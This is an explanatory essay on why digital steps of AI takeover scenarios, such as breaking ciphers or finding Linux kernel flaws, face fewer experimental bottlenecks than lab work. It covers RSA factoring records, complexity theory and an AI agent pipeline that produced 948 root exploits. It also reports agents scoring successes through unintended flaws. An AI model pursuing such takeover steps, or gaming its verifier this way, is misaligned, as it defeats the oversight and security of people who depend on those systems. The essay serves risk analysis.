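# Why software and cyber operations are less limited by missing information than physical engineering

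## Problems of computation and problems of missing information

Some problems are hard because finding the answer takes a lot of calculation, and others because nobody has yet measured the facts needed to solve them. The difference matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because a machine that thinks much better or faster than people would finish the calculation sooner but would still have to wait for the measurements.

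One argument about AI risk applies this difference to takeover scenarios, in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. Researchers divide these scenarios into steps such as acquiring money, breaking into computers or building machines. According to the argument, writing software and attacking computer networks are mostly problems of calculation, while steps that need new hardware or a wet laboratory, where people handle cells and chemicals, are mostly problems of missing measurements. More intelligence would therefore speed up the digital steps first.

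As a rule of thumb, it is plausible that software and cyber operations are less limited by missing information than physical engineering. It is less clear how far this holds in detail, because a lot of software work involves waiting for tests, and researchers have answered some laboratory questions by calculating from existing data.

### Two kinds of hardness

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number, the product of two 135-digit primes. Its digits provide all the information needed to find the primes, because only one pair multiplies to that number, but finding them takes a lot of computation. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reported factoring it on 19 September 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year, so the run used about 1,100 processors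 at once. Checking the result takes one multiplication, which a laptop finishes in far less than a second.

Factoring is an example of computational hardness, the difficulty that remains when the solver knows all the relevant facts and only has to work out the answer.

Now suppose someone holds between one and five fingers behind their back and asks how many. A child and a supercomputer each have a one-in-five chance of guessing right. A good psychologist might do slightly better by knowing which numbers people tend to pick, but that knowledge comes from having watched people before. Looking behind the person's back would settle the question. This is information-limited hardness, because the known facts fit several answers and only a new observation, not more thinking, can decide between them.

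Joseph Traub, a computer scientist at Columbia University, helped found information-based complexity, a branch of mathematics that studies problems of this second sort. His paper *A brief history of information-based complexity* (Traub, 2009) defines them as problems whose information is "partial, contaminated, and priced". Information is partial when the measurements fit more than one state of the world, contaminated when they contain errors, and priced when each one costs something, as it does for an oil company that sets off shocks in the ground to learn what lies below. For many such problems, Traub notes, getting the information costs more than computing with it.

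Traub (1998), in *A Continuous Model of Computation*, describes an exact measure of the limit set by missing information, called the radius of information. It is the smallest error bound that a solver can guarantee from the information available, and it is the same for every possible algorithm. In the finger game, a player who guesses "three" when the number could be anything from one to five is wrong by at most two. No other guess guarantees a smaller error, however intelligent the player is, so the radius is two. If the player learns that the other person is holding up more than two fingers, guessing "four" reduces the maximum error to one. Looking at the fingers reduces it to zero.

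The same problem can be hard in both ways. In the planted clique problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a population, say a million, know each other. A club whose members all know one another is then hidden among them, and a solver must find it from the full list of acquaintances. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey of such problems, divides this one into three regimes by the size of the club. Below a threshold of twice the base-2 logarithm of the population, about 40 for a million people, no procedure can succeed, because chance alone produces groups of that size that look just like the club. Above the threshold, the solver can in principle find the club by checking every possible group, but for clubs of 50 or 100 members that search would take far too long. The known fast methods start to work when the club's size is around the square root of the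 population, here about a thousand members.

The lower boundary is a theorem, while the upper one marks the best methods found so far. The survey leaves open whether an efficient method exists in the middle regime. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) likewise warns that computational limits should be treated critically, since most of them rest on the assumed difficulty of some other problem.

One good idea can remove a computational barrier, while an information barrier remains until somebody makes an observation. This difference favours the argument about AI. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, puts the 2,048-bit numbers of the RSA series beyond the reach of ordinary computers, but that judgment covers only known methods. Rumours of a fast general method for factoring were circulating in November 2026, though The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified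 AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of one as of 25 November.

### Why full visibility is not enough

Software is unusually open to inspection. A person or machine with the source code can read every instruction, whereas a biologist cannot measure every molecule in a cell. Observability is how much of what matters in a system the solver can read or measure, and for a program with published code it can be close to total. Even so, someone who has read all the code may not know everything about the program.

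A program's behaviour can be hard to work out even when all of its code is visible. For example, a very short program could read two whole numbers greater than one, multiply them, and print "open" if the product equals RSA-896. A beginner could understand every line, but before September 2026 nobody had published an input that would make it print "open", and finding one took 30 GPU-years.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, if a question about what a program does has different answers for different programs, no single method can answer it correctly for every program.

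The proof starts by supposing that a checker could read any program and report correctly whether it computes squares. Given a program A that may or may not finish, we can write a new program that accepts a number, runs A, discards A's output, and then returns the square of the number. The new program computes squares if A finishes and returns nothing if A runs forever. Checking it would therefore reveal whether A finishes, but Turing had already proved that no method can do this for every A. The same argument works for almost any other behaviour, such as "contains no bugs".

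These theorems rule out a method that works on all programs. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is correct, write in restricted languages that make proof easier, or use tools that catch many faults but not all. The theorems do show that work remains after reading the code. Engineers have to reason about the program and also run it, one input at a time, to see what happens, so even the most visible systems need tests.

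### Four questions

A problem's field only partly determines whether it is closer to a problem of computation or one of missing information. Four questions help to place it.

The first is observability, as defined above. The second is the money, time and computing that one trial takes. A system can be easy to observe but hard to test. For example, satellites and weather stations have made the Earth's climate one of the best-recorded systems in science, but nobody can rerun the last century with less carbon dioxide and compare the results.

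A third question is how clear the result of an attempt is. A verifier is a procedure that gives a definite verdict on whether an attempt worked. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Multiplication is a perfect verifier for factoring. Many physical experiments have nothing comparable, and a weak verifier makes testing slow as well as uncertain. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, traces much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, doctors need a very large study to tell the effect from chance. Drugs with large effects get through trials much faster.

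The last factor is the consequence of a failed test. Someone guessing a phone's four-digit code can test each guess easily and get a perfectly clear result, but the problem is still very hard if the phone erases itself after ten wrong guesses. With a copy of the phone's memory that they can restore after each failure, the same person can try all 10,000 codes. A private copy of this kind, on which attempts leave the original untouched, is a replica. Software is easy to copy when the attacker has it, so the difficulty of an attack depends heavily on whether they do.

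*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, gives a similar list of factors to explain why automation has gone further in some sciences than in others: the cost and speed of feedback, how well intermediate states can be observed, how reversible interventions are, how freely researchers can manipulate what they study, and how much accountability attaches to the final claim. Accountability matters a good deal in medicine but presumably very little to an AI system trying to seize power.

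### Thinking time and testing time

A simple model makes the argument easier to examine. Let the total time for a project be

T = C/s + (N/r)L

where C is the time the project needs for thinking at human speed and s is the factor by which AI speeds up the thinking. N is the number of sequential tests, meaning trials that have to wait for one another because each depends on the last result. L is the wait for each test. The remaining letter, r, is the factor by which better thinking reduces the number of tests, for instance by picking more informative ones.

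To use invented numbers, suppose two projects each need 100 days of thought, and AI does the thinking 100 times faster. The software project also needs 1,000 one-minute tests, which take just under 17 hours in total. The laboratory project needs 20 tests of two weeks each.

| Project | Thinking (days) | Testing (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, human speed | 100 | 0.7 | about 101 |
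| Software, s = 100 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Laboratory, human speed | 100 | 280 | 380 |
| Laboratory, s = 100, r = 1 | 1 | 280 | 281 |
| Laboratory, s = 100, r = 4 | 1 | 70 | 71 |

The same gain in thinking speed makes the software project about 59 times faster but the laboratory project only about 1.35 times faster. Increasing thinking speed further barely helps the laboratory, since even instant thought leaves 280 days of waiting. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took.

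Raising r helps. If better thinking cuts the tests to a quarter, the laboratory project takes 71 days. If it cuts them to a single test, the project takes 15 days, a 25-fold gain. This is the most that raising r can achieve unless the project can do without testing altogether.

The formula does not depend on whether a project is digital, so it gives the same result for a software project with 20 two-week tests as for the laboratory project. Amodei makes a related point when he lists existing software infrastructure among the things that move at their own speed. The argument therefore needs evidence from specific cases that digital work has short waits.

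The model is crude in other ways. It counts only tests that must follow one another, so a thousand dishes of cells grown side by side count as one test, and a laboratory with enough robots could have a small N. It treats L as fixed, although a better instrument may shorten it. It has no term for money or computing power. It also assumes that a failed test only wastes time, but one mistake while breaking into a guarded network can raise the alarm and end the attempt.

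Still, it shows that people who accept that AI will think very fast can disagree enormously about laboratory work, and that their main dispute is over r.

Two examples from mathematics suggest why the dispute is hard to settle in general. Suppose one of 1,000 successive changes to a program introduced a fault. An engineer who tests the versions in order may need 999 tests. An engineer who tests the middle version, discards the half that cannot contain the fault and repeats needs ten. Better thinking has given an r of about 100, but it can't give more, because a pass-or-fail answer can at best halve the list of suspects. Somebody who already works by halving gains nothing from being cleverer. (Traub cites the same halving strategy as the optimal way to find where a continuous function crosses zero.)

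The second example, also from Traub, concerns integrals, the many-variable version of the area under a curve. Guaranteeing an answer within a tenth for every reasonably smooth function of ten variables takes on the order of ten billion samples. Sampling at random points takes on the order of a hundred, but the answer is then only probably close. So r can be very large where people currently choose their tests badly or demand more certainty than they need, and close to one where they already choose well. Which of these describes cell biology or chip-making is an empirical question.

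### Who makes the argument

No single well-known text sets out the whole argument about takeover. Its parts come from different places, and the oldest part served as reassurance.

The writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he argues against the idea of the Singularity, in which machines smarter than people build still smarter ones and soon solve every technical problem. Kelly imagines that such a machine appears on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data and the missing experiments take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles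 without a collider. A simulated cell might run fast, but someone would have to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their own pace.

In the model's terms, Kelly holds that L is long and N is large, and he writes as if r were not far above one. He gives good reasons for the first two claims. For the third, he gives examples but no estimate, though he grants that AI may speed up discovery a great deal.

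Kelly concludes that his readers can relax. That may follow for the problems he discusses, such as ageing and nuclear fusion. But the scenario he quotes and mocks begins with an AI absorbing all the unused computing power on the Internet within hours. His objections don't apply to that step, because it doesn't depend on growing cells or running a collider. The argument about AI risk incorporates most of what Kelly wrote about experiments and applies it to the order of events.

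Amodei takes a position between Kelly and the people Kelly was criticising. In his essay on the good that powerful AI could do, he proposes asking of any task how much being smarter helps with it, and how soon. He lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence. They include the speed of the outside world, which corresponds to L, and the need for data, which is a large part of what makes N large. Human constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, also lengthen the wait, and physical laws set absolute limits.

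Intrinsic complexity, the remaining item on his list, is not clearly either kind of problem. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so even vastly more computing power or much better measurements extend the forecast only slightly.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because experiments take time and scientists must repeat them a minimum number of times. To run ten times faster, the invented laboratory project above would need an r of about 7.6, which would cut its 20 rounds of tests to fewer than three. But Amodei also expects progress to speed up because many projects will run in parallel and new methods will shorten experiments, for example by replacing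 work on live animals with work on cells.

His best evidence that progress is often limited by a lack of thinking comes from history. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He adds that the same few researchers make major discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Both points have merit, but they draw only on successes. Estimating how many tests a cleverer scientist could have skipped would also require looking at the ideas that seemed just as good on paper and then failed in the laboratory. Some of his critics think he is far too cautious and argue that enough thinking could replace most experiments.

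*AutoResearch AI*, a survey of existing AI systems, places each science on a scale from research by humans alone to research by AI alone. Computing and mathematics are closest to the AI end. The survey attributes this to code, proofs and datasets already being in a form that machines can run, repeat and check, so a system can soon test its ideas with a compiler, test suite or proof checker. Chemistry and materials science come next, in cases where a robot laboratory searches a limited set of recipes for a measurable goal. Wet-lab biology and medicine are less automated, and feedback there is slower and more expensive. The survey found no field in which AI reliably leads the research and humans only assist.

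The argument predicts that ordering, but other factors could explain it. The survey assigned positions on the scale by judgment, not by measuring speed. Most people who build research agents are computer scientists, who would naturally try them first on their own subject, and language models have had a great deal of code to learn from. The survey also reports a weakness within computing. Running a program shows whether it works and whether a score went up, but not whether the question was worth asking, and the systems in the survey were much less reliable at choosing important problems and abandoning poor ones than at writing and running code.

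## Code-breaking: a problem can be fully visible and still out of reach

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, which anyone with the key can turn back. A code-breaker who intercepts the ciphertext can usually look up how the cipher works, because cryptographers publish their designs and rely only on the key staying secret. Code-breaking requires no physical experiments, such as growing cells or testing metals. But at least one cipher can't be broken by any computer, however big, so digital problems are not always problems of computation.

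### The one-time pad

In a one-time pad, the key is a string of random letters as long as the message. The sender numbers the letters from A as 0 to Z as 25, then adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again from A after Z. With the key QXBMHV, the message ATTACK becomes QQUMJF. The receiver has the same key and subtracts it to recover the message.

A code-breaker could quickly try all 308,915,776 six-letter keys on the ciphertext QQUMJF. One key gives ATTACK, the key NMPIWC gives DEFEND, another gives RETIRE, and every other six-letter string also comes up exactly once. The sender picked the key at random, so all the keys are equally likely. The search therefore produces a list of everything the sender could have written, which the code-breaker could have compiled without intercepting anything.

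Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, proved in the 1940s that this secrecy is perfect. Someone who knows the general who sent the message may still think ATTACK is more likely than DEFEND, but seeing the ciphertext doesn't improve that guess. Shannon also proved that any cipher this secure needs a key at least as long as the message. Two people would have to share in advance as many random letters as they will ever send, so most systems use short keys instead.

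### How much ciphertext settles the key

With a short key, a code-breaker who collects enough ciphertext will eventually find that only one key makes sense of it. Shannon's name for the amount needed is the unicity distance:

U = H / D

H is the entropy of the key, which is 128 bits for a key of 128 random bits. D is the redundancy of the language, the difference between the information a letter could carry and what it does carry. A letter picked at random from 26 carries about 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 because readers can often predict it from the letters before it. That leaves about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so the unicity distance is 128/3.2, or 40 letters.

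The formula works because a wrong key turns the ciphertext into more or less random letters, and the chance that n random letters form English is about 1 in 2^(3.2n). There are 2^128 keys, so about 2^(128 − 3.2n) wrong ones give readable text. For a ciphertext of 20 letters, that is 18 billion billion wrong keys. For 40 letters it is about one, and for 50 letters the odds are about four billion to one against there being any.

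A code-breaker is therefore limited by missing information with a 20-letter message, but by computation with a 50-letter message in the same cipher. A billion machines that each tested a trillion keys per second would need about 11 billion years to try every key. A cleverer code-breaker might find a flaw in the cipher that shortens the search, but that would reveal what the sender wrote only for the longer message.

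The formula also explains why nobody should use a one-time pad twice. A pad for n letters has 4.7n bits of entropy, so its unicity distance is about 1.5n letters, which is always longer than the message. If the sender encrypts a second message of the same length with the same pad, the code-breaker has 2n letters, which is enough. American and British code-breakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had printed some of its pad pages twice.

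### RSA and the number field sieve

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, avoids the need to share a secret in advance. Each user publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another for decrypting them.

Suppose a user picks the primes 3 and 11. The public key is their product, 33, and an exponent, here 3. To send the number 4, someone computes 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The user raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 again and gets the remainder 4. The private exponent works because multiplying it by the public exponent gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That 20 is calculated from the primes, so anyone who can factor 33 can work out the private exponent.

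So the public key already determines the private key, and the code-breaker needs no ciphertext. On the four questions from the previous section, RSA looks as easy as a problem can be. The code-breaker can see everything relevant, test candidate factors on a private machine with little compute, tell from one division whether a candidate is correct, and fail without alerting anyone.

Testing a possible factor gives a clear result but very little information. A wrong factor leaves a remainder, but the remainder doesn't show whether the guess was close. Each test therefore rules out only one candidate, whereas each test in the search for a faulty program change rules out half of them. The same is true of keys in a good modern cipher, where a key with 127 of 128 bits right produces output as unreadable as a key with every bit wrong.

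Mathematicians have found better ways to factor than guessing. The fastest published method for large numbers on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number. A simplified version can factor 1,241:

- 37² = 1,369 leaves a remainder of 128, and 47² = 2,209 leaves 968.
- Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 352².
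- The product of 37 and 47 leaves a remainder of 498, so 498² and 352² leave the same remainder.
- Therefore 1,241 divides 498² − 352², which equals 146 × 850.
- The largest number that divides both 146 and 1,241 is 73, and 1,241 = 17 × 73.

For a large number, most of the work is finding enough remainders that break into small primes, as 128 and 968 do. Thousands of processors can do this at once because none needs another's result. The final stage, which works out which remainders to combine, is harder to split among processors.

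For a number N, the running time grows roughly as

exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The exact formula adds to the 1.923 a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. Leaving it out makes the formula a poor guide to absolute times but a reasonable one for comparing numbers of similar size. The last column below scales up or down from the 30 GPU-years that RSA-896 took.

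| Size of N (bits) | Exponent | Work relative to 829 bits | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 | 54.8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 862 | 55.8 | 2.6 | 12 |
| 896 | 56.7 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 1,024 | 60.1 | 200 | 900 |
| 2,048 | 81.0 | 230 billion | 1 trillion |

Factoring a 1,024-bit number would take the roughly 1,100 processors used in the RSA-896 run about 300 days. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum today, would take a million processors about a million years. These estimates leave out memory and the awkward final stage, so they are probably too low.

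### The records of September 2026

The factoring record, the 829-bit RSA-250, had stood since February 2020, according to Gudipati (2026) in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Lu works at the AI company Cognition and used graphics processors and AI agents, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. *New RSA number factored* rates RSA-260 as about as secure as a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher, well below 128 bits. Sixteen days later, Weis factored RSA-896.

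The AI mostly contributed programming. Eisele writes that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and Ivezic adds that the processors would otherwise have been idle. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such attacks, attributes the year's records to faster engineering, not to any break in the mathematics.

The table supports that reading. Factoring RSA-896 takes less than seven times the work of factoring RSA-250, and the computing power available to a well-equipped company grew by much more than that in six and a half years. The old record probably lasted because few people wanted to spend months rewriting specialist software for new chips. Once AI agents could do much of the rewriting, the record fell twice in a little over two weeks.

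In terms of the earlier model, AI shortened the thinking but left the amount of arithmetic roughly unchanged. This kind of progress can't go on for long. Making the software a thousand times more efficient, or using a thousand times as many processors, would raise the record from 896 bits to only about 1,170. Reaching 2,048 bits on ordinary computers would take a new factoring method.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

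AI systems have begun to find new methods too. The most striking example so far concerns 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true", and the problem is to decide whether making each letter, or variable, true or false can meet every condition. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Programmers can rewrite thousands of other problems as 3-SAT formulas, including the search for a cipher's key.

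In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some positive constant c. A better method could shrink the exponent, but it would still grow in proportion to n. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, but researchers have assumed it in hundreds of results about which problems are hard.

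On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic soon released a refutation of its own. The new algorithm's running time is given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Apart from some minor factors, it is 2 to the power of

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

times a constant. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, and that is enough to refute the hypothesis. It shrinks very slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of one, the fraction is exactly 1 for a formula with 65,536 variables, so the method saves nothing. It drops to a half when n reaches 2^256, or about one variable for every thousand atoms in the observable universe.

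The real thresholds are even higher. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own settings, that even the better of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) searches for the best settings for this family of algorithms and finds no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the approach will never beat the solvers engineers already use, which learn from each contradiction to avoid repeating it.

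The refutation therefore changes almost nothing for ciphers in use. A formula for finding a 128-bit key has at least thousands of variables, and trying every combination of them would take far longer than trying the 2^128 keys directly. RSA never depended on the hypothesis, since the number field sieve was already much faster than exponential. By the formula above, the sieve needs roughly 2^117 steps for a 2,048-bit number, while trying every possible factor would take around 2^1,000. The refutation also doesn't settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that readers shouldn't expect AI to answer it soon.

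*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible and supports slightly weaker versions of many of the old results. The hypothesis is that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below one, such as 0.99. The new algorithm is consistent with this because its exponent eventually outgrows n^c for every such c.

The refutation has affected one area of cryptography, lattice problems. These concern regular grids of points in many dimensions and are the basis of several post-quantum ciphers, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, mentions that researchers have used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks on some lattices. Its main subject is a separate quantum attack from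 Anthropic, which has the same limitation as the 3-SAT algorithm. Even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of the American lattice standards. The attack becomes more effective as each component of the lattice gets bigger, but the standards keep the components at a fixed size and add more of them for extra security.

### Do hard problems limit a superintelligence?

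In Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, complains that people who fear a superintelligence grant it unlimited computing ability from the start and argue only about how it would get from "bits to atoms". He thinks complexity theory sets limits within the world of bits as well. It classifies problems by the best possible method of solving them, so the limits apply to every solver, however intelligent.

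Adams gives the example of planning the shortest tour of a list of cities. Nobody has a fast method that always works, and finding one would give fast methods for a huge number of other problems. Problems like it are common, so an AI would keep encountering them, just as people do. Engineers could also deliberately make an AI face hard problems, as cryptographers already do to attackers. For example, programmers could build decoys based on hard number problems. Adams concedes that no exact argument yet connects cryptography to AI safety, but thinks hardness is a better basis for discussion than intelligence, which has no agreed technical definition.

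If this is right, it weakens the argument about takeover. Kevin Kelly objected that thinking can't replace experiments, while Adams objects that there may be a limit to what better thinking can achieve even where no experiments are needed.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answered an earlier version of this argument, made by the writer Ramez Naam. Gwern first replies that the complexity theorems usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, while real agents can make do with good answers to typical ones. For example, by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Planning software has handled 3-SAT-style formulas with over a million variables.

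Gwern also notes that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors. Two solvers can face the same growth in difficulty while one is a thousand times faster or has a thousand times as many machines. A small advantage can be enough to win a competition. On Gwern's figures, a chess program that scores 94% against the world's best player in single games would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says much the same about robots taking over. They would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not the ability to solve every hard problem.

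An agent can often solve an easier problem instead. Gwern argues that the difficulty of factoring is among the least important influences on a real system's security, because an attacker who steals a password or key doesn't have to break the cipher.

I don't expect the first two replies to work against ciphers themselves. A nearly correct key doesn't work, cryptographers pick problems whose typical cases are hard, and they choose keys long enough that a thousandfold speed-up would still be far too little for an attacker. Adams seems to be right about a well-designed cipher that an attacker has to break directly, and Gwern about most other things an AI might compute. Fortnow's posts support this division. In 2022 Fortnow suggested that machine learning might bring most of the benefits of a fast method for every NP problem while leaving cryptography intact. In November 2026 Fortnow could hardly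 think of a practical use for such a method except breaking codes.

Even the claim that ciphers are out of reach has become less certain. Adams wrote that serious people are mostly not worried about AI making cryptography useless. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet traffic relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and are as old as the methods. The companies did not name the affected ciphers or disclose their own methods, but they said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the American post-quantum standards were unaffected. They recommend moving faster to those standards, which replace RSA and related systems, so the flaws are probably in those older systems.

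Adams's essay relies on problems that people believe are hard, though no one has proved this for RSA. Shannon's theorem about the one-time pad doesn't depend on any such belief, so it would still hold whatever anyone discovered about factoring or even P versus NP.

Replacing weak ciphers is also slower than finding the weaknesses. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before the public did, expect to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones sooner.

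## Finding flaws in the Linux kernel

Searching programs for security flaws fits the argument about AI better than code-breaking does. Cryptographers design ciphers so that a wrong guess reveals nothing, but flaws in ordinary software are accidental and usually have no such protection. A program that mishandles its input may crash, and the crash often shows roughly where the mistake is.

The strongest evidence so far comes from Linux, the operating system on most web servers. Its central program, the kernel, allocates memory and processor time, and controls the hardware and what every other program may do. Ordinary users have limited rights, but the administrator's account, called root, can read or change almost anything. Some kernel flaws let an ordinary user gain root's powers. Security researchers call this local privilege escalation, "local" because the attacker must already be able to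 run programs on the machine. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

In October 2026 OpenAI used a system of AI agents to search the kernel for flaws of this kind. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, the system confirmed 948 of them and drafted patches, at a cost of about $1.2 million.

### Why the kernel suits AI agents

Anyone can download the kernel's source code, roughly 40 million lines, along with a record of the changes since 2005, and test it in private. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a whole computer, so an agent can run the kernel inside one, attack it, and restore a saved copy if it crashes. A failed attempt uses a little computing time and alerts nobody. The virtual machines in this run were realistic. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) describes them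 as isolated and running a standard version of Linux with its security protections switched on.

The agents could also tell, without asking a person, whether an exploit had worked, because it either turned an ordinary user's access into root access or didn't.

Even this verifier had a fault at first, because it checked only that the agent had become root and not which flaw it had used. *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks reached root through a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to test. Root access is equally useful to an attacker however they get it, but OpenAI wanted to know which of the suspected flaws were dangerous, and those 20 successes were evidence about the wrong flaw. OpenAI tightened the procedure after finding the problem.

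The search is also easy to divide up. An agent testing the code for one kind of network connection doesn't have to wait for another to finish testing the file system. The run may need a huge number of tests, but only the few that concern the same flaw have to be done in sequence. In the model from the first section, N is small and L, the wait for each test, is short.

### From suspicion to exploit

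In *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, Leong (2026) describes how the agents divided the work. Scouts picked parts of the kernel that seemed worth examining, and analysts read them for suspicious logic. A third group tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine. Exploit agents then tried to turn the reproduced flaws into working attacks, and the system drafted patches for people to review.

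| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing code | 5,034 areas with 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel |
| Discovery | 2,308 suspected flaws, found in 12 hours |
| Reproduction | 1,724 flaws reproduced in 30 hours, or 74.7% |
| Exploitability | 1,169 working root exploits, plus 291 demonstrations that leaked information |
| Removing duplicates | 948 distinct flaws with a working root exploit |

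To reproduce a flaw, the agents had to make the kernel visibly misbehave. They wrote small test programs and ran them alongside tools that detect memory errors. The agents failed to reproduce 584 of the suspected flaws, but that doesn't show the code was sound. Antipov attributes the failures to a lack of time or of the right conditions. One possible reason is that much of the kernel operates particular devices, which a virtual machine may not imitate.

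Reproducing a flaw doesn't show that it is dangerous either. Many flaws only let a user crash the machine, not take control of it. The exploit agents had to find out which flaws allowed a user to take control.

The press reports agree on the main figures, but some summarize them misleadingly. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which quotes the news site Axios, presents the 948 exploits as a subset of the 1,724 reproduced flaws, which would mean 55% of those flaws led to root access. But OpenAI reached 948 by removing duplicates from 1,169 exploits, and the 1,724 may still contain duplicates. If so, the true share is higher, perhaps as high as 68%.

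Most of the nearly 1,000 flaws that OpenAI found were still unfixed at the end of the ten days that the run and its analysis took, although Leong opens by saying that OpenAI found and fixed them. Radar Digital reports that by then 61 flaws had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. Linux developers did some of this work independently. The remaining 545 flaws had not reached any of these stages.

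A patch is harder to check than an attack. Engineers can quickly confirm that a patch stops the old exploit, but they have a harder time making sure it doesn't slow down or break something else on one of the many kinds of machine that run Linux. So OpenAI's researchers reviewed each flaw and its patch before sending them to the kernel's maintainers, who then had to judge them for themselves.

### Cost and model strength

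The run used $1,213,430 in API credits, the amount a customer would pay OpenAI for the same use of its models. That is $1,279.99 for each of the 948 flaws, which Antipov and Radar Digital give as $1,279 and Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives as about $1,280. The total includes the cost of investigating suspected flaws that were not confirmed, but not the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its findings.

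For comparison, OpenAI looked at the prizes that hacking contests have paid for similar exploits. At those rates, the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, or roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each, which is 16 to 55 times what they cost to produce. Nobody could have sold them all at those prices, which reflect how rare such exploits used to be.

In July 2026, OpenAI carried out a similar run with its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which exploited 166 distinct flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and released in November. It found 5.7 times as many flaws, even though Linux developers had spent three more months fixing and strengthening the kernel.

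Some of that increase came from spending more. At October's price per flaw, July's budget would have paid for finding about 400 flaws, or 2.4 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol found. OpenAI may also have improved the system around the model between the two runs, so the model probably doesn't account for all of the remaining gain.

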